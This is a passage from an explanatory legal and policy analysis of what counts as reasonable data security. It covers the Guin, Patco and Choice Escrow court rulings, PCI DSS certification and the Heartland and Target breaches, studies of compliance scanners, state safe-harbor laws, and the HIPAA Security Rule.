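Counting breaches in Ohio before and after 2018 would not be enough to measure the law's effect. Quinn Emanuel cites national figures of 1,278 incidents in 2019 and 3,158 in 2024, an increase of about 147%. If Ohio's count had doubled over those years, it would have grown more slowly than the national count, but the law might not have been the reason. Comparing companies that adopted frameworks with companies that did not could also mislead, because the adopters were probably more careful to begin with.

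A better study would follow similar companies in Ohio and in neighboring states without such a law, and record which safeguards they added after 2018 and how often attackers got in. Lawsuit counts could not replace those data, since suits might fall because fewer people were harmed or because the people who were harmed no longer expected to win.

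## Three court rulings on reasonable security: Guin, Patco and Choice Escrow

Years before Ohio passed its act, defendants were already offering their security programs as evidence of care. In 2006 a federal judge in Minnesota accepted that evidence from a student lender that had lost a laptop containing borrowers' records. Two federal appeals courts later considered thefts from business bank accounts under a statute that makes the bank justify its security, and ruled against one bank and for the other. In both thefts, someone used a customer's login details and got past software meant to recognize the customer's computer.

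### Guin v. Brazos

In September 2004 a burglar stole a laptop from the home of John Wright, a financial analyst who worked in Maryland for Brazos, a nonprofit student lender based in Texas. Wright's work on loan portfolios sometimes required individual loan records, and Brazos had sent him databases with borrowers' personal information seven times, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The data on the laptop was unencrypted, and investigators never found the machine. Brazos could not tell whose records were on it, so it wrote to all its customers, about 550,000 people according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2006).

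One of them, Stacy Guin, found no sign that anyone had misused his information, but he sued Brazos for negligence. He argued mainly that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law on financial institutions, required Brazos to encrypt customer data on laptops.

The security rules under that Act mostly describe a process. *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* (Tschider, 2023) summarizes them as requiring an institution to run a security program, put someone in charge of it, train staff, oversee suppliers, identify risks and design safeguards against them. Judge Richard Kyle held that the Act neither required encryption nor forbade working with sensitive data at home. He concluded that Brazos had complied because it had written security policies and current risk assessments. He granted summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when there is no factual dispute for a jury to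 decide.

E-TIPS's *US Court Finds Corporation Not Negligent for Failing to Encrypt Database* (2006) reports that Kyle also relied on the policies in deciding the ordinary negligence claim. He found no breach of the duty of care because Brazos had written policies and had trained Wright, who followed the policies when he transmitted and used the data.

That is good evidence that Brazos's staff followed its policies, but it doesn't show whether the policies should have required more. Suppose thieves take one work laptop in fifty each year, and a notification letter costs 50 cents. Writing to 550,000 customers then costs $275,000, so each unencrypted laptop of this kind carries an expected notification cost of $5,500 a year, not counting any harm to borrowers. Encrypting one laptop would surely have cost less. On these assumed figures, Brazos fell short of due care under Hand's formula, but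 Kyle's ruling depended on the Act and the policies, not on the price of encryption.

Guin also had no injury to sue over, which weakens the ruling as support for process evidence. In ASIS International's *To Encrypt or Not to Encrypt* (2006), the lawyer Jeffrey Neuburger attributed this ruling and a similar one for Wells Fargo to the lack of damage. Both courts cited a 1982 case holding that a threat of future harm is not enough. Guin would therefore have lost even if Brazos had lacked a security policy. Eric Sinrod, a partner at Duane Morris, told the same publication that other judges might read the Act more broadly, and that results could change once a claimant had suffered identity theft.

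### The Article 4A test

The bank cases arose under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that Maine and Mississippi both enacted in 1991. It covers electronic transfers by businesses, while a separate federal statute covers consumers. A business whose money disappears does not have to prove that its bank was careless. Instead, the loss can move between the two sides in steps:

1. The bank bears the loss of a transfer that the customer did not authorize, and must refund it with interest.
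2. The loss moves to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure and the procedure was "commercially reasonable." The bank must also prove that it accepted the payment order in good faith, and in compliance with the procedure and the customer's written instructions.
3. The loss moves back to the bank if the customer proves that the thief was not someone with access to its payment systems and did not get the login details from a source it controlled.

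The last step will not help a customer whose own computer leaked the password.

A judge, not a jury, decides whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The procedure does not have to be the best available. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under a different one, the law treats the procedure the customer chose as reasonable.

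Like an Ohio company raising the safe harbor defense, a bank in this position must prove that it followed its own program. But under Article 4A a judge also decides whether the program was good enough for the particular customer, and a memo recording that managers had considered the question would not settle it. Article 4A also largely replaces negligence law in these disputes, so the bank rulings are relevant to due care only by analogy.

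Both courts relied on guidance that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of federal banking regulators, issued in October 2005. The guidance divided proof of identity into something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a bank card) and something the user is (a fingerprint). The regulators considered any one of these inadequate alone for high-risk transactions. Where a bank's risk assessment found such a gap, the bank was to add another factor, layered security or other suitable controls, and to adjust its program as threats changed. The guidance combined a fairly specific minimum with a process for going beyond it.

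### Patco v. People's United Bank

Patco, a small property developer and contractor in Sanford, Maine, used Ocean Bank's online service mainly for payroll. It paid its staff on Fridays, always from computers in its own office, and its largest payroll payment was $36,634.74.

Following the 2005 guidance, Ocean Bank, a division of People's United Bank by the time of the theft, carried out a risk assessment with its software supplier, Jack Henry, and classified online banking as high-risk. By January 2007 it had installed the supplier's "Premium" security package. As Chief Judge Lynch (2012) explains in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, the software checked passwords, recognized customers' computers and compared each transaction with the customer's habits, producing a risk score from 0 to 1,000. A score above 750, or a payment above a dollar threshold that the bank could set,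 prompted challenge questions that the customer had chosen and answered in advance.

The bank first set the dollar threshold for challenge questions at $100,000. In June 2008 it lowered the threshold to $1, which it defended as a way to catch low-value fraud. From then on, Patco had to answer the questions every time it made a payment.

This made the questions much less useful, even though it sounds stricter. Keyloggers, malicious programs that record what people type, were already a common problem in banking. A customer who types the same answers every week gives a keylogger many chances to record them along with the password. The company behind the risk-scoring system had warned in 2005 that challenge questions were a less secure, short-term measure, and it recommended asking them only when something looked suspicious.

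On May 7, 2009, someone used a Patco employee's ID, password and answers to challenge questions to send $56,594 to people Patco had never paid. The payment came from a computer and an internet address that Patco had never used. Its risk score was 790, whereas Patco's earlier scores had generally ranged from 10 to 214. A high score automatically triggered only the challenge questions, which appeared for every payment anyway and which the thieves could answer. Nobody at the bank reviewed the scores, and five more transfers followed.

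| Date in May 2009 | Amount | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $56,594.00 | 790 |
| 8 | $115,620.26 | – |
| 11 | $99,068.00 | 720 |
| 12 | $91,959.00 | 563 |
| 13 | $113,647.00 | 785 |
| 14 | $111,963.00 | – |
| **Total** | **$588,851.26** | |

Patco learned of the theft from a routine notice of returned payments, which the bank mailed to the home of one of Patco's principals because some of the thieves' account numbers were invalid. The principal read it on the evening of May 13, and Patco called the bank the next morning. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

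The thieves may well have succeeded because of the $1 threshold. With the old threshold, Patco's ordinary payments would rarely have prompted the questions, so a keylogger would have had little chance to capture the answers. The score of 790 on May 7 would still have prompted the questions, and three failed attempts would have locked the thieves out. But the old setting would not have stopped the transfers of May 11 and 12, which were under $100,000 and scored below 750.

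The trial court held that the bank's procedures were commercially reasonable and ruled for the bank. In July 2012 the First Circuit reversed, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on a bank's liability for this kind of theft, according to Orrick's *First Circuit Holds Bank May Be Liable For Customer Losses* (2012). Lynch reasoned that the bank had increased the risk of fraud by asking the questions on every payment. The bank then had warnings that fraud was probably under way, but it did not review the payments or tell the customer, though it could have done both. She stressed that the combination of these failures, not any single one, made the system unreasonable.

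The bank argued that it had taken Patco's circumstances into account by building a profile of its habits. Lynch replied that the profile played no role, because the bank did nothing with the results. The bank also ignored the statute's instruction to consider each customer's payments when it applied a uniform $1 threshold. Patco's expert testified that all her other bank clients with the same package had added manual reviews or some other safeguard. People's United itself had used tokens, devices that generate one-time passwords, since at least January 2008. By May 2009 Ocean Bank had seen at least two frauds in which the thieves knew the customer's passwords and answers to security questions.

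Lynch sent the case back to the trial court rather than giving Patco an outright win, and she left open what duties a customer has when its bank's security is unreasonable. The two sides still disputed whether Patco had known about optional e-mail alerts. They also disputed whether a keylogger had caused the theft, because a scan by Patco's consultant had deleted part of the evidence. Lynch suggested that they consider settling.

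### Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until real estate sales closed, then wired it from an account at BancorpSouth. The bank offered four safeguards: passwords, software that recognized employees' computers, daily limits on transfers, and "dual control," which required a second employee to approve each payment using a separate login. Choice declined the daily limits. It also declined dual control, for which it had to sign a waiver acknowledging the risk.

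In November 2009 a manager at Choice, Jim Payne, forwarded to the bank a warning about thieves who used viruses to steal login details and wire money abroad. He asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. A bank employee replied that the bank could not block only foreign wires, and again recommended dual control, explaining that a hacker with one person's details could not then send a payment. Payne refused because a colleague was often in the office alone.

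A Choice employee later picked up such a virus. On March 17, 2010, a thief used that employee's password, imitated the characteristics of the employee's computer and ordered a transfer of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth sent the money.

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Judge Wollman (2014) started from the 2005 guidance, which both sides accepted as the standard. A password plus a recognized computer satisfied its call for two factors. But the bank's own expert acknowledged that by 2009 and 2010 criminals could imitate a customer's computer, so Wollman thought two factors alone might no longer have been enough. The bank won because it had followed the guidance and then offered the stronger protection of dual control as threats changed, which matched what similar banks generally did.

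Wollman considered it quite unlikely that two employees would fall for the same scam. Suppose each of Choice's two authorized users has a 2% chance of infection in a year. If the infections are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one user's details is about 4%, and the chance of getting both is 0.04%, so dual control cuts the risk roughly a hundredfold. But colleagues share networks and forward each other's e-mail, so one infection may make the other more likely. If it raises the chance of the second to 25%, those probabilities become 3.5% and 0.5%, and dual control cuts the risk sevenfold. That would still be a large gain for a safeguard that takes a few minutes per payment.

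Choice objected that dual control did not suit such a small office. Wollman noted that the colleague Payne had mentioned could not send payments, that both authorized users worked full time, and that the second approval could come hours after the first. Closing dates are known in advance, so Choice could plan for them. Choice's own expert conceded that dual control could be reasonable in the circumstances. Wollman also rejected the argument that a reasonable procedure must include a person reviewing every payment. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers.

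The bank still had to prove good faith, which Wollman treated as a separate requirement. He wrote that "technical compliance with a security procedure is not enough," because the bank must also apply the procedure in the way both sides would reasonably expect. Choice pointed to the memo line on the stolen payment, "invoice:equipment," an odd entry for an escrow company. But Choice's wires ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, and this one was not its largest. The bank employees' only job was to route orders that had already passed the checks. Wollman contrasted this with a Michigan case in which a bank had allowed $5 million in overdrafts from an account that usually held nothing.

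He also revived the bank's claim that their contract required Choice to pay the bank's legal fees. The security news site Krebs on Security reported in *Ruling Raises Stakes for Cyberheist Victims* (2014) that legal experts expected this to discourage later victims from suing.

### Documents, choices and operation

Kyle relied mainly on documents and on evidence that Wright had followed them. His approach would probably have favored Ocean Bank, which had a risk assessment, a security package that its supplier had assembled to meet federal guidance, and signed agreements with its customer. Lynch examined how the safeguards operated, and the bank lost on that evidence. If she had heard Guin's case and the claimant had been injured, she might have asked Brazos harder questions, such as whether other lenders encrypted laptops in 2004 and why a portfolio analyst needed records that identified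 individual borrowers.

In Choice Escrow the parties hardly disputed how the safeguards had operated, because Choice conceded that the bank had complied with its procedure. Wollman concentrated on which controls the bank had offered and why the customer had refused one. Documents mattered here too, but the waiver and the e-mails recorded a specific warning and the customer's refusal of a safeguard that would probably have stopped the theft. An insecure bank could have a general security policy more easily than it could have records like these.

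Differences in the facts explain most of the two appeals courts' apparent disagreement about whether a bank must review suspicious payments. Ocean Bank's software had already flagged the payments, Patco's habits were so regular that the thefts stood out, and the bank had weakened its challenge questions. BancorpSouth had no comparable warning, and Choice's payments followed no pattern.

Lynch's emphasis on warnings creates an awkward incentive to avoid risk scoring, since a bank without risk scores can't be faulted for ignoring them. Utah's legislators addressed a similar concern by providing that a risk assessment does not count as actual notice of a threat. Article 4A limits the problem by making judges consider what similar banks do, so a bank that avoided monitoring tools after its competitors had adopted them would struggle to defend itself.

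*Bank's Security Measures Held "Commercially "Un"reasonable"*, a commentary by the law firm Pierce Atwood, argued that Patco had far-reaching implications for every business that holds customer data, because the case concerned how a company deploys and uses its technology. The argument is sensible, although a retailer sued for negligence does not start with the burden that Article 4A places on a bank. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) takes a similar position on data security generally. Under its cost-benefit test, a well-designed control does not protect an organization that implemented it badly if proper implementation would have been worth the cost. One of its examples is a company that decides to train everyone who handles certain data and then overlooks an entire office.

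### Why few breach suits reach this question

Most suits over stolen personal data end before a judge weighs evidence about patching, passwords or monitoring. The defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss, which requires the judge to assume that the claimant's allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Tschider found in 2023 that no case analyzing a company's cybersecurity duty had gone beyond that stage, and that courts gave little direction when they did discuss duty. Her example is a 2019 ruling on a Facebook breach, in which a federal judge in California accepted that the company owed users a duty of care but did not examine what adequate security would have involved.

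Several rules end cases early. Guin failed partly for lack of injury. Even when a claimant has lost money, the economic-loss rule in some circumstances bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. Tschider thinks the rule will probably block claims by organizations and, in a few states, by individuals too. Some courts find that the defendant owed no duty. The Sedona Conference cites a 2010 Illinois appeals decision to that effect and thinks a 2019 ruling by Georgia's Supreme Court points the same way.

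Claimants also have trouble describing what the company did wrong. In *Razuki v. Caliber Home Loans* (2018), a federal court in California observed that the claimant could have compared the company's security measures with those of other companies. But companies usually keep such details confidential, and a claimant who needs internal records to survive a motion to dismiss normally can't get them until the suit has survived it.

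If a suit survives, both sides have reasons to settle. The company may face thousands of claimants, and handing over its security records would be expensive and embarrassing. The claimants may still fail to prove injury or causation. Bank customers also settle. In 2012, Krebs on Security reported that a California escrow firm that had lost nearly $400,000 won a settlement covering the loss and its legal fees. Other companies can seldom learn from a settlement whether the defendant's security was reasonable.

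Article 4A avoids many of these obstacles. The customer can point to an exact sum missing from its account, the bank must justify its procedure, and a judge can decide commercial reasonableness without a jury. This helps explain why clear rulings on security come from bank thefts, even though thefts of personal data affect far more people. It also means the rulings concern businesses that negotiated with their banks and could refuse a safeguard, a choice that hospital patients do not have.

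Choice Escrow is a clear example of a court deciding that a defendant's security was reasonable. A later negligence case, *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), also reached summary judgment. Leading Market had sued Silverpop, its service provider, over a breach. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, ruled against Leading Market because it had offered no evidence of the security standards ordinarily used in Silverpop's industry, so the court did not have to decide whether Silverpop's security was good enough. Published frameworks can help claimants, since an expert who compares a company's practices with a recognized standard supplies some of the evidence that Leading Market lacked.

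## Payment card certification and the Heartland and Target breaches

In the bank cases, a judge decided whether the security was good enough. The payment card industry mostly settles that question privately. Companies that accept cards follow a common standard, outside firms certify many of them, and the card networks enforce the standard by contract. Heartland and Target had both been certified before they suffered two of the largest card thefts on record.

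### How the standard works

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard dates from 2004, when Visa led the program. Since 2006 it has been published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded and govern together. The standard's twelve broad requirements contain 851 separate controls, according to *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020). Many are much more specific than anything in the NIST framework. For example, a shopping site may not send login details unencrypted, regardless of its own risk assessment.

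Every organization that stores, processes or transmits card data has to comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Merchants prove their compliance to their acquiring bank, which handles their card payments, and the banks answer to the card networks. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how the checks work. A merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own security, and an approved scanning vendor probes its systems over the internet every quarter. Merchants with more than about 6 million card transactions a year must also have a qualified security assessor visit to inspect configurations and interview staff. Merchants with fewer than a million don't need this visit, so most merchants rely on the questionnaire and the scans.

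The questionnaire depends heavily on honest answers. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. They also found no direct legal penalty for lying.

The merchant chooses and pays the firm that checks it. Approved scanners with known prices charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. Full compliance costs far more, up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants, according to the chairwoman's opening statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanning firm may lose customers to a lenient one. The Council partly offsets this by testing scanning firms before approving them, and it can later remove their approval.

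A merchant's duty to follow the standard comes from its contract with its bank and the bank's contract with the card networks. No federal law requires merchants to comply. The Council publishes no schedule of penalties, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports of fines between $5,000 and $100,000 a month. A merchant can also lose the right to take cards. Park and Hastings doubt that banks enforce these terms firmly, because a bank that punishes a merchant may lose the merchant's business.

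### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 businesses, about 4.2 billion transactions a year. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, explained the breach at a workshop, which Cheney (2010) wrote up in *Heartland Payment Systems* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The attackers used SQL injection, entering database commands into a web form that failed to screen them out. The form's code was about eight years old, and neither internal nor external audits had caught the flaw.

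The attackers got into Heartland's corporate network in late 2007. They spent almost six months hiding and trying to reach the separate network that handled payments. They installed software that copied card numbers as they moved through Heartland's systems. Federal prosecutors later put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million.

An assessor found Heartland compliant in April 2008, when, according to the dates Carr gave, the attackers were already inside the corporate network. Carr said assessors had certified the company several times while the flaw was there. He thought the standard had some value but called it a minimum that most companies exceed.

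Heartland disclosed the theft on January 20, 2009. SC Magazine reported that Visa kept the company on its public list of compliant processors for several weeks, marked as under review, and removed it on March 13. Removal could have been ruinous because merchants must use compliant processors. An analyst told the magazine that removing Heartland was almost like telling all of its customers to leave. But according to Electronic Payments International, Visa let the company keep processing payments under strict conditions and planned two years of probation after recertification. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) recorded that Heartland announced on May 1 that it was compliant again and that Visa was to relist it on May 4.

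The settlements were a heavier penalty for Heartland than the seven weeks off the list. In January 2010 it agreed with Visa to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the affected Visa cards, and it settled separately with American Express and Mastercard. At the highest reported rate, a year of contractual fines for known noncompliance would have come to $1.2 million, about a fiftieth of the maximum Visa settlement.

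### Target

Auditors certified Target's payment card security in September 2013. That November, thieves entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the checkout terminals and installed malware that copied card data. They took about 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers. Target later acknowledged that its security team had seen signs of the intrusion and decided that the signs did not need immediate follow-up.

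Banks that had to replace the stolen cards sued Target for negligence. In December 2014, Judge Paul Magnuson of the federal court in Minnesota allowed most of their case to proceed. The banks alleged that Target had disabled a security feature and failed to heed warnings as the attack began. Like Patco's complaints about Ocean Bank, these allegations concerned how the company ran its safeguards, and a recent certificate was not grounds for dismissing them at that stage.

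Target then settled, agreeing to pay $10 million to customers, up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, about $39 million to other banks and credit unions, and $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia. No court ruled on what the September certification proved about Target's care.

### Compliance judged after the breach

The card industry denied that such cases discredited the standard. In March 2009, Ellen Richey, Visa's head of risk, said that no breached company had yet turned out to be compliant when it was breached. On this view, Heartland's certificate was mistaken or out of date.

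The claim is very hard to refute, because someone decides whether the company was compliant after learning how the attackers got in. The standard requires companies to guard against most of the usual methods. For instance, merchants must protect their web applications against SQL injection, so a successful injection attack is strong evidence of a violation. Treating every breach as proof of noncompliance would make it impossible for any breach to count as evidence against the standard.

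Even an investigator with no such bias would usually find something wrong in a thorough inspection, whether or not anyone had broken in. Suppose each of the 851 controls applies to a company and has a 99.9% chance of being in order on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all are in order is 0.999⁸⁵¹, or about 43%. If each control is in order 99.5% of the time, the chance falls to 1.4%.

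The card networks also have an interest in finding that a breached company was noncompliant. A network can fine a merchant if noncompliance led to a breach, and it can defend its standard by blaming the company. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa may have removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant processors mainly to protect itself in future lawsuits, since both had been confirmed as compliant when they were breached.

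Testing Richey's claim requires knowing how many companies in general are compliant. Maffei (2014), in *Opening Statement*, told a House hearing after the Target breach that Verizon had found only 11.1% of the companies it surveyed in 2013 fully compliant. If compliance had no effect on breaches, an investigator would have about a 31% chance (0.889¹⁰) of finding no compliant company among ten breached ones, and about a 3% chance among thirty. Finding none among many breached companies would therefore be good evidence for the standard, but only if investigators examined those companies no more closely than Verizon examined the companies it surveyed.

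The industry also replies that certification describes a single moment. A company may pass its assessment in April and open a hole in its firewall in May. This is fair, and true of any certificate. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off repairs and then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. According to Fox Rothschild, Heartland fell out of compliance some time after its April 2008 audit.

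A lapse after certification can't explain the Heartland breach, because the flaw the attackers used was years old when the assessor arrived. It also can't explain the breach at Hannaford, a grocery chain where malware on the stores' servers copied card data at the checkout. Documents obtained by the House committee showed that Hannaford learned on February 27, 2008, that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certification the next day. A lapse is more plausible at Target, whose certificate was about two months old when the thieves broke in.

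If certification covers only the day of the assessment, it is weak evidence of due care at the time of a later breach. A company certified in April and breached in December would need records of what its staff did in between.

### Tests of the scanners

Rahaman and colleagues tested the certification process by building a working shopping site with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. The Council's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29. The team then hired six scanning services, four of them on the Council's approved list, without telling them about the experiment. After each scan, the team fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan, until the site passed.

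All six services certified a site that still had serious flaws. The strictest found 21 of the 29 flaws and required repairs to all 21. The most lenient, which was not on the approved list, found seven and required only three repairs. Every service noticed that the site's database was open to the internet, which should be an automatic failure, but four passed the site anyway. None noticed that the site sent login details unencrypted.

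None of them found the SQL injection flaws in the login pages either, the same type of flaw that attackers had used to get into Heartland. A site with these flaws was as likely to pass as one without them, so the certificate was no evidence of whether a site had them (a likelihood ratio of 1). Price was an unreliable guide to quality. One approved service charged $495 a year and used the scanning system of another that charged $2,995, and the two got identical results.

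The sample is small, especially since two of the six shared a system. The test also left out on-site assessors, whom the team could not study without the firms' cooperation. Outside scanners are also constrained because aggressive probing can disrupt a live shop.

Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. They found that 1,031 of the sites (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading outside scripts without checking that nobody had altered them. More serious flaws were less common. About 14% of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted and 5% exposed a database port, but none used the default database password.

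The team did not check whether these sites had passed their scans, but assumed that most had because banks require it. A site might have a flaw because a scanner missed it or because its bank never asked for the scan report. Either way, the standard was not controlling what merchants did. The study recorded flaws, not break-ins, so it can't show how many customers the flaws harmed.

The Council was fairly receptive to the findings. It passed them to the companies that run its tests of scanners, and said it changes those tests to stop scanning firms from learning the answers. It also warns or removes firms after customers complain, but a merchant that has passed an easy scan has little reason to do so.

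### An audit of the standard itself

Better scanners would not help with dangers the standard omits. Stevens and colleagues examined what could go wrong at an organization that followed its standard exactly. They went line by line through the 2016 card standard, the federal rules for protecting tax data and a security standard for the electric grid, and recorded every control that could leave an organization insecure. They discarded any issue on which they could not agree.

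They found 148 problems, 46 of them in the card standard. Eight of the 46 were high-risk. Most involved processes that the standard did not define well enough. For instance, merchants had to correct weaknesses found by penetration testers, but the standard set no deadline and assigned no one responsibility for the work. Other requirements relied on antivirus software alone to stop malware.

The standard's safeguards applied only to the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security at all elsewhere. Attackers could break into a neglected part of the network and move from there to the card data. At both Heartland and Target, the thieves started outside the systems that handled card payments.

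Two other provisions discouraged extra precautions. An assessor had to examine a company's wireless scanning and automated monitoring only if the company used them, so a company that skipped them could not fail that part of the assessment.

Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. Only one expert reviewed the card standard, and he confirmed 18 of the 20 problems put to him. His organization belongs to the Council, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which supports the study's literal reading of them.

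The count of 46 is weak evidence of how often these gaps lead to breaches, because the researchers rated the dangers by judgment and had no breach data. Many companies also do more than the standard requires. Still, the audit had some effect. By the time the study appeared, the Council's working group had extended the safeguards to the whole network in its draft of version 4 and was considering the comments on vague wording.

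### Low compliance and weak sanctions

Verizon's reports suggest that few companies maintain full compliance. Park and Hastings cite rates of 43.4% in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, and attribute the 2023 drop to companies preparing for version 4 of the card standard. They blame weak enforcement and compare the standard with HIPAA (the American health privacy law), the GDPR (the European data protection law) and NIS2 (the European network security law).

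| Regime | "Success rate" | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card standard | 32% | Share of organizations in full compliance |
| HIPAA | 92% | A formula based on how few organizations received penalties |
| GDPR | 87% | The same formula |
| NIS2 | 70% | Projected share of EU member states with a national law in place |

These numbers are not comparable. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings divided the number of penalties by the number of organizations, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from 1. In 2022 American regulators penalized 22 organizations out of perhaps 2.5 to 3 million, which gives a rate of about 92%. The multiplier is arbitrary. With 1,000 the rate would be 99%, and with 100,000 it would be between 12% and 27%.

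The formula also produces higher scores when enforcement is weaker. A regulator that never penalized anyone would score 100%, so the formula can't support the conclusion that stronger enforcement produces more compliance. Park and Hastings's structural criticism doesn't depend on these rates, so this flaw doesn't affect it. They propose an independent body to monitor merchants and publish their compliance status, which would remove the bank's conflict of interest. They prefer publicity to larger fines, which might lead some merchants to stop taking cards.

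Heartland's $60 million settlement is some evidence against the view that sanctions are weak. A company that expects to pay heavily for a breach has a reason to prevent one even if nobody enforces the standard beforehand. That incentive is weaker for a small shop, which may go bankrupt before it can pay.

### Do compliant companies suffer fewer breaches?

The best evidence for the standard in this dispute is a survey of 670 security practitioners by the Ponemon Institute and Imperva, a security company. In *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*, Eddy (2011) reported that 64% of compliant organizations had suffered no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of noncompliant ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that noncompliant organizations were about 1.7 times as likely to have had a breach.

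Imperva sells data security products and had an interest in this result. The figures come from practitioners' reports about their own employers. The compliant companies may also have been more careful to begin with. On the other hand, companies that monitor their systems may notice more intrusions, as in the Indiana survey.

Judging compliance after a breach can also make compliance look more protective than it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 800 are compliant and 200 are not, and 40% of each group suffers a breach, so compliance makes no difference. If a quarter of the 320 breached compliant companies then lose their certification, or conclude that they can't have been compliant, 80 companies change groups. The compliant group now has 240 breaches among 720 companies, and the noncompliant group has 160 among 280. In a survey, 67% of compliant companies and 43% of noncompliant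 ones would appear to have avoided a breach. That 24-point gap is almost as large as the 26-point gap in the real survey.

Nobody knows how many respondents reclassified themselves this way, and the standard may well have prevented some breaches. A better study would record each company's compliance status before the period in which it counts breaches. Among the practitioners surveyed, 88% did not support the claim that compliance reduces the number of breaches.

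### The standard in Nevada and Washington law

Two states wrote the card standard into their liability rules years before Ohio's 2018 act. The Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* requires any business in the state that accepts payment cards to comply with the current version of the standard. A business that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. Since 2021, a violation has counted as a deceptive trade practice.

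Nevada thus made a private standard binding. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) identifies a drafting error in the law, which refers to compliance dates set by the standard or the Council, although each card network sets its own. The mandate may also help claimants, who could argue that a violation is negligence per se. Because the standard is detailed, the usual objection of vagueness is weaker than it is against a duty of "reasonable security."

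Nevada's protection covers a business that "is in compliance," but the section doesn't specify who decides this or whether a certificate is enough. If a court accepted the industry's view that companies are never compliant when they are breached, the protection would never apply. A court would probably resist an interpretation that made the clause useless, but the company might still have to prove the state of hundreds of controls on the day of the breach.

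The Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors*, in force since July 2010, makes payment processors, and businesses that handle more than 6 million card transactions a year, liable to banks for the cost of replacing cards after a breach. The bank must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the breach. But the company is not liable under the section if it had encrypted the data, or if an annual assessment had validated its compliance within the year before the breach. The law treats the assessment as "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so a card network can't remove the protection by revoking the assessment afterward.

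The rule is easy to apply because a court need only check a date and a certificate. Target's certificate was about two months old when the company was breached, which would seem to satisfy the timing condition. Hannaford's assessment would be harder to judge, because the theft began before the certification and the section does not define when a breach that lasts for months occurs.

Washington's rule also treats the certificate as conclusive even when the assessor was wrong. The exemption matters only when a bank could otherwise prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the breach, so it protects only careless companies that hold a recent certificate. However, it covers only claims under that section, and a bank can still sue for ordinary negligence where the economic-loss rule allows it.

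## Hospitals: security attestations, HIPAA and the breach record

The survey evidence for the card standard came from practitioners describing their own employers. Hospitals allow a better test because researchers can compare what they claimed about their compliance with the breaches they reported. American law requires hospitals to report any breach of patient data affecting 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which posts it on a public list.

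### What the Security Rule requires

The HIPAA Security Rule is a set of federal regulations on electronic patient data. It applies to health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Each organization must make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to all the electronic patient data it holds, called a risk analysis, and then reduce those risks to a reasonable level.

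A HIPAA risk analysis has to cover every system and location that holds patient data. In a 2024 penalty notice to Children's Hospital Colorado, HHS rejected the hospital's earlier analyses because they left some of these out. The hospital had no adequate analysis until February 2021, nearly three years after HHS first pointed out the problem.

The Rule labels its more specific safeguards "required" or "addressable." An organization must adopt every required safeguard, such as regular review of system logs. It must adopt an addressable safeguard if it decides that the safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. Otherwise, it must record why not and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable. Encryption of stored data is addressable, so a clinic may leave its records unencrypted if it records a sound reason.

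The retailer in the Ohio example might have qualified for the defense by writing a memo that rejected the second login factor. A memo under HIPAA gives weaker protection, because HHS can find the decision unreasonable.

### Credit for recognized security practices

*Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires HHS to consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include NIST's cybersecurity standards and guidelines, and the health-sector practices published under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The organization chooses which to follow.

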